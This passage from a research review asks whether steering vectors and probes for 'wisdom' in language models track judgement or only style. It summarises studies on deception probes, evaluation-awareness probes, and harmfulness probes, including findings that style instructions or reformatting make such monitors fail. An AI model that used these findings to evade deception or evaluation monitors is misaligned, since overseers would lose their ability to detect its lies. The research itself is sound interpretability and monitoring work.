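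Logistic regression does much better because it can use the blunt wise texts and the reflective unwise ones, where wording doesn't match the label. But the best-fitting weights still add 4.4 to a text's score for reflective wording and only 2.2 for a sound decision (in log-odds, the scale on which this classifier adds up evidence). So, like the other three methods, it ranks the reflective advice to invest above the blunt advice to keep the savings. Its high cosine also falls when there is a lot of noise spread evenly in every direction, because the classifier's direction then moves back towards the difference of means. And if wording and soundness coincided in every text, no method could separate them.

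Im and Li tested these methods on real activations, but they didn't deliberately add a confound to any of their datasets. In their idealized mathematical example, each positive activation equals its negative partner plus one fixed shift. The principal component of the differences is undefined in this case because the differences don't vary. The difference of means recovers the shift exactly, even when the shift is mostly style.

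Im and Li's results are also less one-sided than the multiple-choice accuracies suggest. When they steered free-form answers and had GPT-4 rate them, the classifier's vector had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviours. On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, adding the difference of means made that answer less likely, on average, for all seven behaviours, while the classifier's vector made it slightly more likely. Im and Li explain that the vector is meant to move negative examples to where the positive ones are, so an example that is already there gets pushed somewhere else. On that account, v describes the distance between two particular sets of texts, and going further along it won't necessarily give more of the trait.

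Research on concept vectors outside steering has the same problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses how to find the direction of a confound in order to remove it. Classifier weights can be sensitive to noise, so it describes an alternative called a pattern vector. But if the confound is correlated with the concepts that matter, the pattern vector points towards "a superposition of confounding and causal concepts". The usual precaution is to take all the examples from one class, which amounts to matching them on everything else. For wisdom, the equivalent is to match the wise and unwise texts on style.

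### Whether successful steering singles out one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a vector doesn't necessarily represent wisdom just because it makes a model's answers wiser in some measurable way, since many different vectors can have the same effect.

Their argument concerns logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each logit is to each entry of the activation. Now suppose there is a direction v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

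J(v + v₀) = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing in the output. One can add any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many vectors with the same effect, and no amount of watching the model's behaviour could show which of them is "the" trait.

The proof uses three stated assumptions: the model's functions are differentiable, the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and at least some pushes affect the output. It also needs the push to be small. These conditions are mild, but they don't guarantee that the ignored direction v₀ exists. A typical vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has entries, so every direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that large models respond to few directions in practice. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that the model ignores on one prompt may matter on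 another.

Their experiments cover five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they computed v from 50 contrastive pairs, added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v, and compared the answers steered with and without this addition. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

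Another test compared the difference of means with a principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the difference between their results never exceeded d = 0.26. The oddest case was sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but gave similar results. Both vectors may work, but their results would also be similar if neither had much effect at the strength tested.

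I find the theory more convincing than the experiments. A random vector of length 1 may be too small next to v to matter. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as v, it changed the logits, and for truthfulness in Qwen it changed them slightly more than v had. They emphasise that replacing v with an unrelated vector of the same length changed the logits more. In Qwen, the added vector had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of the replacement. But the unrelated vector is about 1.41 times as far from v as the sum of v and the added vector is, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. Some of their other results also exceed the threshold they set, including a d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in one comparison, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

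The modest version of their claim is supported even without these experiments. If we delete the quality part of the vector in the invented example, the remaining vector is pure style and has a cosine of 0.99 with the original, so a model steered with either one would probably write much the same answers.

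## Testing whether a direction reads style or judgement

A direction found by contrasting wise and unwise texts may mostly capture style, so researchers need a way to check whether it captures judgement. Work on other traits, mainly harmfulness and deception, offers four tests that would also work for wisdom.

### Probes and AUROC

Most of this work uses probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. A probe usually projects the activations onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold. That direction is learned through training, as in logistic regression, and may differ from the difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction along which the two averages are far apart can still separate the examples poorly if the activations within each set also vary a lot along it. In the last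 section's invented example, the trained classifier relied less on style than the difference of means did, so a confound that skews a trained probe will probably skew a difference of means too.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold.

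For example, with the large style gap, the four answers to Maria scored 13.3 (reflective, keep the savings), 12.8 (reflective, invest), 0.5 (blunt, keep) and 0 (blunt, invest). The sound answer scored higher in three of the four possible pairings of a sound answer with an unsound one, so the AUROC for soundness is 0.75. In the fourth, the blunt advice to keep the savings scored lower than the reflective advice to invest. The AUROC for reflective wording is 1, because both reflective answers outscored both blunt ones. On a test set with only the first and last answers, the two that an ordinary collection would contain, the AUROC would be 1 for either property.

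### Comparing the probe with a word count

The easiest test is to train a second classifier on the words of the texts instead of the activations, and see whether it does as well as the probe.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this for probes that detect malicious prompts. Such a probe uses the activation at a prompt's last token to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. They trained probes on pairs of public datasets, one harmful and one harmless, using models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every combination. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same prompts. These classifiers count how often each n-gram (here, one to three adjacent words) occurs in each class, and add up the evidence from the n-grams in a new prompt. The classifiers' accuracy ranged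 from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most combinations.

One can sort these datasets nearly perfectly without a language model, so the probes' high accuracy is no evidence that they detect anything deeper than vocabulary, though they may. A word like "bomb" is real evidence of harm, and even a probe that used the full meaning of every prompt could score only slightly above the baseline of 0.95.

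The result also depends on how good the baseline is. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries four inputs: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character sequences worked best, so using only single words would have made the baseline too weak. The amount of data also matters. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500. It did worse on sentiment, partly because word counts can miss that a phrase like "not bad" is praise.

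A probe that clearly beats the baseline may still be reading style. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) describes a method that samples 30 answers to a prompt and looks for the main ways their activations differ. The axes it found, such as formality and sarcasm, had a precision of 72.8% when matched against the stylistic changes that eight people had asked for. Precision was 38.4% when the method used a numerical summary of the text instead of the model's activations. Activations contain a good deal of information about style that simpler measures of the text miss.

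For wisdom, the baselines would be two classifiers, one trained on the words of the wise and unwise answers and the other on their length. If either classifier separates the wise answers from the unwise ones well, a high AUROC for the wisdom direction on the same answers isn't evidence of judgement. Even if both fail, the direction could still be tracking some other feature of style.

### Changing the content and keeping the form

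Wang and colleagues began to suspect their probes when they tested them on new datasets. They had trained each probe on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful sets. On two other harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points, to between 0 and 43%. One probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma classified every harmful prompt in HarmBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues report drops of 15 to 99 points overall, but the drops on Dolly, a new harmless set, ranged from 4 to 21 points.

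These figures show that the probes would make poor safety filters, but not why. Each new dataset contains only one class, so accuracy depends on where the threshold falls. If every prompt from a new source scored a little lower, a probe could miss all the harmful ones and still rank them above the harmless ones. AUROC on a set containing both classes would have distinguished this shift in scores from a real loss of information.

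Their next experiment is more informative. They had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Since the rewrites are harmless, a correct probe should classify them as harmless, and the reported accuracy is the share for which it did. That share was between 8% and 37%. For example, an accuracy of 24% on the AdvBench rewrites means that the probe wrongly flagged 76% of them as harmful. (The caption of the results table describes this as high accuracy on the rewrites, which doesn't fit the numbers in it.)

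GPT-4o then paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites, keeping their innocent meaning, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. So the probes had mostly been responding to phrasing that malicious prompts tend to share. They also responded to single words, wrongly flagging 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The choice of classifier made little difference. Before the paraphrasing, logistic regression and a small neural network were both right on only about 23 to 30% of the rewrites.

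Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to detect it. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset. But these were the original prompts, and the rewrites are stranger. The rewriting instructions were to use innocent words that sound or look like the harmful ones, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model might well read that as a misspelled question about money laundering. Some of the false alarms could therefore come from the rewriting, and asking the models whether the rewrites were harmful would have helped to test this.

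Averaging a model's activations can yield a direction that follows meaning even when the wording barely changes. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, worries that supposed emotion circuits in language models detect words like "devastated" rather than emotional meaning, because the test texts name the emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested their emotion vectors on prompts that name no emotion. They had extracted each vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging the model's activations on stories about one emotion and subtracting the average across emotions. In one test, a user says "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the number changes. According to Anthropic, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose becomes life-threatening. However, Sofroniew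 and colleagues think their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

To adapt the Tylenol test to wisdom, we can change a number in the question and keep the answer the same. Maria's $9,000 is all she has. If she had another $200,000 in the bank, the advice to invest the $9,000 would be much easier to defend. A direction that reads judgement should then score that advice higher relative to the advice to keep the savings. This comparison is needed because a large bank balance might shift every score for reasons unrelated to the advice.

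### Changing the form and keeping the content

The opposite test keeps what a text does and changes how it sounds. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) ran a large version of this test on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with a system prompt asking for a false answer. Kumar trained probes on the activation at the last token of each answer. At the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

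Kumar then added a style instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", to both system prompts and applied the same probes to 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each style. The table gives the AUROC.

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
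| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean of the eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

In the largest model, the probe performed close to chance in every style. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and so overwrite the features the probe had relied on. This doesn't explain why the 1B probe did worse than the 4B one, since the 1B model was the worst at following style instructions.

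These probes had easily beaten a word-count baseline, so a probe can pass the first test and still fail badly on style. Subtracting the reported advantage from the probes' scores puts the baseline's AUROC at about 0.48 to 0.56. This is surprisingly low, given that the false answers in the published examples are chattier ("Absolutely!", "It's a fascinating molecule"). One possible reason is that every question appears once with each label. If one answer is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier that has learned the question's topic words will tend to guess the wrong label.

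Kumar also trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the plain answers plus four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic). On the other four styles, which were not in the training data, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

For the 27B model, however, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on the plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles. About seven eighths of the apparent improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied training added only 0.06. It helped most with sarcasm, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. Someone who tested a wisdom direction at a single layer could easily be too confident that it reads style or that it reads judgement.

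Kumar's claim that deception isn't a single direction also needs qualifying. Kumar tested it by reducing the activations to their top principal components before training the probe. With one component, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. With five it was at least 0.908, and with fifty at least 0.994. But the full linear probe also scores each activation along a single direction, and it reached 0.998. So the result shows that the direction in which activations vary most isn't the one that best separates honest from deceptive answers. Kumar's transfer results are better evidence against a universal direction. Probes trained on one of three kinds of deception (instructed false answers, role-play, and answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs) had AUROCs of 0.147 to 0.874 on the other kinds.

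Form includes more than tone, as research on evaluation awareness illustrates. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether a prompt is a test or ordinary use, and researchers look for it with probes trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used both test and ordinary prompts, with some of each in benchmark format and some in casual format. The table shows the share of each of these four groups that the probe classified as tests.

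| Training data | Benchmark-style tests | Casual tests | Casual ordinary prompts | Benchmark-style ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style tests and casual ordinary prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual data had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. Tone hardly affected it. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary prompts in formal academic language but kept their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. A wisdom direction might likewise be unaffected by a change of tone and still depend on something like paragraph structure or the order of an answer's points.

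The second probe may have reached 100% by learning to recognise a dataset, so training on all four groups may not have fixed the problem. The "casual tests" are opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and nothing marks them as tests. Devbunova, the study's only author, used one model and acknowledges that these prompts are only a proxy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic.

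A light paraphrase can make a direction fail. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. When some words were replaced by synonyms or the sentence structure was changed, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60 for every model.

A failure of this kind can have two causes. The probe may have picked up the wrong feature, or the model may not represent the property clearly when the text takes an unfamiliar form. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, inverting the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered text to separate the two causes. For simple statements in their original form, the probes for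 Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Even the retrained probes did worse as the model assigned the text lower probability, including on questions the model could answer correctly, so retraining can't always fix a probe.

To run this test on wisdom, a researcher would take a direction extracted from ordinary wise and unwise texts and apply it to good and bad advice in several registers. The four answers to Maria are the smallest possible test set. Reporting the AUROC both within each register and across all answers would be useful, since some failures appear only when a blunt answer is compared with a reflective one. If the direction failed on blunt advice, training a fresh probe on blunt answers alone would show whether the model still distinguished good advice from bad in that register.

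### Checking the labels against what the text did

A trait label often records what somebody asked the model to do. In Kumar's data, "deceptive" means that the system prompt contained an instruction to answer falsely, but 29 to 41% of these answers, depending on the model, contained the truth. For instance, the 4B model was told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge, but it replied that the North American beaver is "renowned for its incredibly complex and elaborate lodges".

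The probes distinguished these failed lies from honest answers almost perfectly, which they shouldn't have done if they were detecting false answers. For the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.998 with successful lies and 0.999 with failed ones, and for the 27B model it was 1.000 and 0.998. The check for whether a lie had succeeded was crude. It only looked for the reference answer in the text, so it counted a reply that mentioned "World War II" as a lie when the reference said "WWII". But such errors can't plausibly explain near-perfect scores on both groups. The probes were detecting either an intention to deceive or just the instruction to do so, and Kumar thinks the second is more likely.

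This also limits what the varied training achieved, because a probe that works in pirate speech and in sarcasm may have learned to recognise the instruction in any style. A direction can be robust to style without being sensitive to what the answer did.

The persona-vector pipeline would create the same ambiguity for wisdom, since a model told to be unwise may still tell Maria to keep her savings, and one told to be wise may talk her into the restaurant. A researcher could rate each recommendation against the facts in the question, ignoring the system prompt, and then compare how good and bad recommendations written under the same instruction score on the direction. If they score alike, the direction tracks the instruction to be wise rather than the quality of the decision.

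Some deception probes are deliberately trained to predict which instruction the model received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes for which the model gives the same factual statement under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The classifier predicts which prompt was used, and it ignores the last five tokens so that it can't rely on the truth of the statement. Using the same statement removes differences in wording but leaves the effect of the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and notes that the training data for some of those presented as deception probes actually teaches them to detect lies. To know what a probe measures, one has to check how its training examples were labelled.

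It may also matter whether the model was told to behave a certain way or did so by itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed deception were worse at detecting spontaneous deception. By analogy, we might get a more useful direction if we gave the model no instruction about wisdom and sorted its answers by the quality of their recommendations, instead of telling it to answer wisely or unwisely, though nobody has tried this.

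*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines a case where two possible labels agree on every training example. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be reading either. With a rival, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

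When a Gemma model always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in the rival cases, so it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it does show that the true bit could still be read from the activations. Likewise, a very low score for sound advice would not show that the model had no information about soundness. Held-out accuracy also doesn't show which label a probe follows. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were both perfectly accurate on new cases with allies, but with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the other 0.986.

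### What the harmfulness and deception studies leave open

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kumar tested advice. One can usually recognise a harmful request from the request alone, and check a factual answer against a reference. Judging whether a recommendation is sound requires combining it with the facts of the case, which a model may do less reliably or not at all. Kumar's evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one author and one model family, and all the lies in the main experiment were told on instruction.

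The two studies make it likely that a direction from badly matched texts will depend on their form, but they leave open whether a better direction for judgement exists. Wang and colleagues had some reason to think one existed for harmfulness, because the models could recognise harmful prompts when asked. For wisdom, it would make sense to start with the same check, by asking the model which of two recommendations in the same register is better. If it can't answer reliably, a direction extracted from its activations may fail every test above simply because the model doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

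## What steering along such a direction changes

Researchers can also find out what a wisdom direction contains by steering a model with it as the model answers questions like Maria's, then checking whether the advice improves or only the tone changes.

Adding a vector that is mostly style could still improve the advice. In the invented example with the 80-point style gap, adding v once moves an activation 80% of the way from blunt to reflective (3.2 out of 4) and 50% of the way from unsound to sound (0.5 out of 1).

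This calculation assumes that moving an activation towards the activations for sound advice makes the model give sound advice. A similar assumption is plausible for style, because reflective wording is much the same whatever the question is. But the sound choice depends on the question. Maria should keep her savings, and the driver should get the brakes checked. The same vector can help with both only if it makes the model use an ability it already has, such as weighing the facts it was given. Some steering seems to improve reasoning, as a later section describes. As before, the evidence comes from other traits.

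### Whether knowledge changes along with manner

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", which means chronically helpless. A judge model rated each answer for the trait and for coherence. They also tested the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. For every persona except hallucinating, MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the models' free text incoherent.

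Izawa and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the personas. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and copy different information from earlier tokens. The researchers computed a difference of means for each head's output and measured how much it contributed to the difference for the whole attention step. In each model, the same three heads in a single layer contributed most for all six personas. In Qwen, the researchers set the output of these heads and the top heads in two other layers to zero. When told to adopt a persona, the model then showed much less of it, but its MMLU score and coherence stayed stable. Removing random heads didn't reduce the persona in this way.

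A model's manner can change a lot while its knowledge stays the same. If "wise" works like "humorous" or "passionate", a wisdom vector would change how the model talks and little else. But none of the six personas is a kind of competence, and the one exception, hallucination, is the persona most directly about accuracy. A trait defined by the quality of answers might therefore affect competence too, though making a model less accurate is probably easier than making it more accurate. MMLU is also a limited test here, because Maria's question requires very little academic knowledge, and a model could keep all of its knowledge and still weigh her facts badly.

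*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the intended trait.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as conscientiousness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
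| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. They say a Marie Curie vector changes the style of an answer without bringing in what the model knows about her life. The result for pirates doesn't fit this explanation well, because talking like a pirate takes little knowledge. A separate experiment on steering strength also reversed the order in the table, with persona archetypes reaching some of the highest peak scores and personality traits peaking lower. Public figures did worst in both experiments, so that result seems better supported than their general explanation.

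The high score for personality traits doesn't show a gain in competence either, because the judge rated whether an answer sounded conscientious and nobody checked whether the model did more careful work. For wisdom, the relevance scores may matter more. Steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for staying on the user's topic, while answers from the two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4. Good advice to Maria depends on details like the five years when she can't withdraw the money, and a model that drifts off topic is likely to miss them.

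### An "expert" vector and answers marked for quality

"Expert" is about as close to a competence trait as any style in these studies. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told models to adopt one of 12 styles, and a judge model compared each answer with one written without a style instruction. When the models were told to be concise, the judge rated their answers more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons. Cho and colleagues then tried to fix this in Llama 3 by adding a vector for "expert" while keeping the instruction to be concise. With the vector, the judge rated the answers more expert in 66% of comparisons, up from 28%, but more concise in 37%, down from 81%.

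The judge rated how expert the answers seemed, and the study didn't test whether they became more accurate. The vector may have worked mainly by making the answers longer and more technical. The two texts in the published example of a contrastive pair for "expert" differ mainly in jargon, and models usually wrote more when told to be expert. A wisdom vector of this kind could turn "No. That's your emergency money" into three thoughtful paragraphs that give the same advice.

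Another result from the study shows that a vector can mainly change a trait other than the one it is named after. Cho and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to be polite and added a vector for "efficient", because politeness had made the answers seem less efficient. Efficiency rose only from 44% to 46% of comparisons, while politeness rose from 70% to 96%.

*Persona Matters* comes closer to measuring competence, because it scored steered answers for quality. The researchers steered three models along seven traits, in both directions, while the models answered ten school questions in science and English. GPT-5.2 marked the answers with the official rubrics, which the answering models had also seen. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, steering towards humour lowered the marks by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards "serious" and "factual" also lowered them. A vector that really made answers more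 factual should have raised the marks, at least in science.

Steering made the model less competent in this experiment. The failures included invented evidence and internal contradictions, which go beyond changes of tone. *Persona Matters* interprets steering more as a perturbation of the model than as a way to control style.

The damage was larger for English questions, which ask students to interpret a text or argue for a view. In Qwen3-4B, the average change in marks was 0.261 in English and 0.070 in science. Advice to Maria is probably more like the English questions, because it requires an argument and no single fact settles it. The study also reports an 11-fold difference for Qwen3-32B, but none of the individual traits had a significant effect in that model, so the smaller ratio from Qwen3-4B is a better guide. The larger model is not necessarily more robust, because the study used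 the same multiplier for the vectors in all three models, and that multiplier can steer one model strongly and another weakly.

### Steering strength and loss of coherence

To compare strengths across models, one can divide the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, calls this the relative perturbation strength:

η = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of h)

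For example, if v has length 3.24 and activations typically have length 20, a multiplier of 2 gives η = 0.32, so the added vector is about a third as long as a typical activation.

In Bas and Novak's experiments, the trait score rose with steering strength up to a low or moderate level and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 across all steered answers, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner when they steered towards a persona than when they steered away from it, perhaps because an extreme persona takes the model further from the text it usually writes.

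Steering fewer parts of a model can bring out a trait more strongly while keeping the text coherent. Izawa and colleagues measured how strongly a persona could appear while the coherence score stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the average attainable trait score was 17.8 when they added the vector to the residual stream, as most studies do, and 60.7 when they steered only three attention heads. If a wisdom vector makes a model ramble, the cause may be where the researcher added it.

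Severe incoherence is easier to notice than the effect of a moderate strength at which the text is fluent and sounds wise but the reasoning is slightly worse, so the moderate strength could more easily mislead a researcher. Raj tried to rule out this damage by setting a limit on it in advance. For each of seven behaviours in four models, he chose the strength that had the largest effect on the behaviour without lowering the score on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks by more than a fixed number of percentage points. He then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them.

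The second test required a clear effect on the behaviour and a loss within a set limit. Among settings that used any steering, 9 of 24 passed with a limit of 1 point, 40 of 55 with a limit of 3 points, and 43 of 56 with a limit of 5 points. A loss as small as 1 point is difficult to measure, which may partly explain the failures at that limit.

Raj tested the models steered under the 3-point limit on 64 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that played no part in choosing the strengths. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the limit, although the sample was small and the fall was clear in only 14 of the 56 individual settings. One possible reason for the larger loss is that a maths problem requires several written steps, and steering can disturb each of them, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. Advice also has to be written out,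 so a multiple-choice benchmark could easily miss damage to it.

The effect on the target behaviour also carried over poorly to free text. Raj had a judge rate answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours. Sycophancy scores changed as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination scores averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steered in either direction, so a researcher who had only steered upwards would have concluded that the vector worked.

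### Vectors that make text sound oracular

A similar pattern appears in tone. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors for 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth, condoning physical force and reporting accurately whether the model can browse the web. They extracted the vectors from multiple-choice questions. To compare steered and unsteered answers, they had a judge model rate each one from 0 to 2 on 15 aspects of its writing, including formality, metaphor and depth of reasoning.

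Steering produced a statistically significant change in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and aspect. Ambiguity increased in 94% of the tests for that aspect, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Formality and the use of evidence fell more often than they rose. Depth of reasoning increased in Qwen but decreased in Llama and Gemma, so whether steered text even seems more thoughtful depends on the model.

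Ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor are all part of how an oracle traditionally talks. They were also rare. When a human annotator checked 120 pairs of answers, fewer than 15% of the pairs contained any of a given one of these features. Most steered answers therefore didn't sound like prophecy, and some of the ambiguity may just be text that had started to break down. A reader or judge could still mistake some of it for depth. (How judges score such answers is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

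Metaphor increased by about the same amount at most of the strengths, which included pushes in both directions along each vector. If metaphor belonged to one end of a vector, we would expect pushing towards the other end to have a different effect. The increase looks more like a result of pushing the model at all, as with hallucination in Raj's experiment.

We can't tell from the study whether steering makes models hedge more. Hedging was one of the original 26 aspects, but Adarsh and colleagues dropped it because the judge and the human annotator agreed too weakly about it. This is unfortunate for anyone interested in wisdom, since hedging is one of the first things they would want to measure.

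Lu and colleagues found a more dramatic version of the oracular style. They extracted an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average activation for hundreds of role-played characters from the average for the model's ordinary helpful persona. They steered models away from the Assistant end while asking questions like "Who are you?" Under strong steering, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Qwen 3 32B more often invented a human life for itself, but it could also sound like a guru. When it was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it told the user that going out and finding the answer was "the only way you'll be free."

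Steering away from the Assistant along this vector moves the model towards characters whom people associate with deep sayings, although nobody designed the vector to capture wisdom. The roles furthest from the Assistant include the prophet in Gemma and the hermit in Llama. Lu and colleagues also found that output quality degraded when they steered far enough in this direction.

A wisdom vector could point either way along this axis, depending on the prompts used to build it. The traits closest to the ordinary Assistant include "pensive" in Qwen and "patient" and "strategic" in Llama, while the fool is among the most distant roles in both Llama and Gemma. A vector for wise minus foolish advice might therefore point towards the Assistant and make the model sound more like a consultant. If the prompts asked for an ancient sage instead, the vector might point away from the Assistant. Both vectors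 could raise a wisdom score, even though they would push the model in roughly opposite directions.

### Correcting the change in tone

Adarsh and colleagues tried to undo some of these changes with a second vector. To correct formality, for instance, they computed the difference of means between unsteered answers that the judge had rated 2 for formality and those it had rated 0. They then added or subtracted this vector while steering with the original one, and had the judge rate the new answer.

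They did this for six aspects, using only answers in which steering had moved the rating from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0. The correction restored the original rating in 78% of cases. It worked best for evaluative language (93%) and worst for repetition (48%). Removing an unwanted feature was easier than restoring a lost one, especially for depth of reasoning, where removal succeeded in 96% of cases and restoration in 63%.

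In about 93% of the successful corrections, the model still preferred the same option on the multiple-choice question. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a little under three quarters of the answers regained their tone and kept the steered behaviour. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers tried increasing strengths on each answer and stopped at the first that worked, and because nobody would know in advance which answers needed correcting. When the researchers checked 484 successful corrections by hand, 74% had no obvious defects, and repetition was the most common problem in the rest.

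The same technique could be used to test a wisdom vector. A researcher could steer with it, use a second vector to return the wording to its usual level of reflectiveness, and check whether the advice was still better than before steering. If the improvement disappeared along with the tone, there would be little reason to think the vector had improved judgement. However, the correction itself might interfere with the advice. In Qwen, restoring formality reversed the steered preference in 39% of the successful cases.

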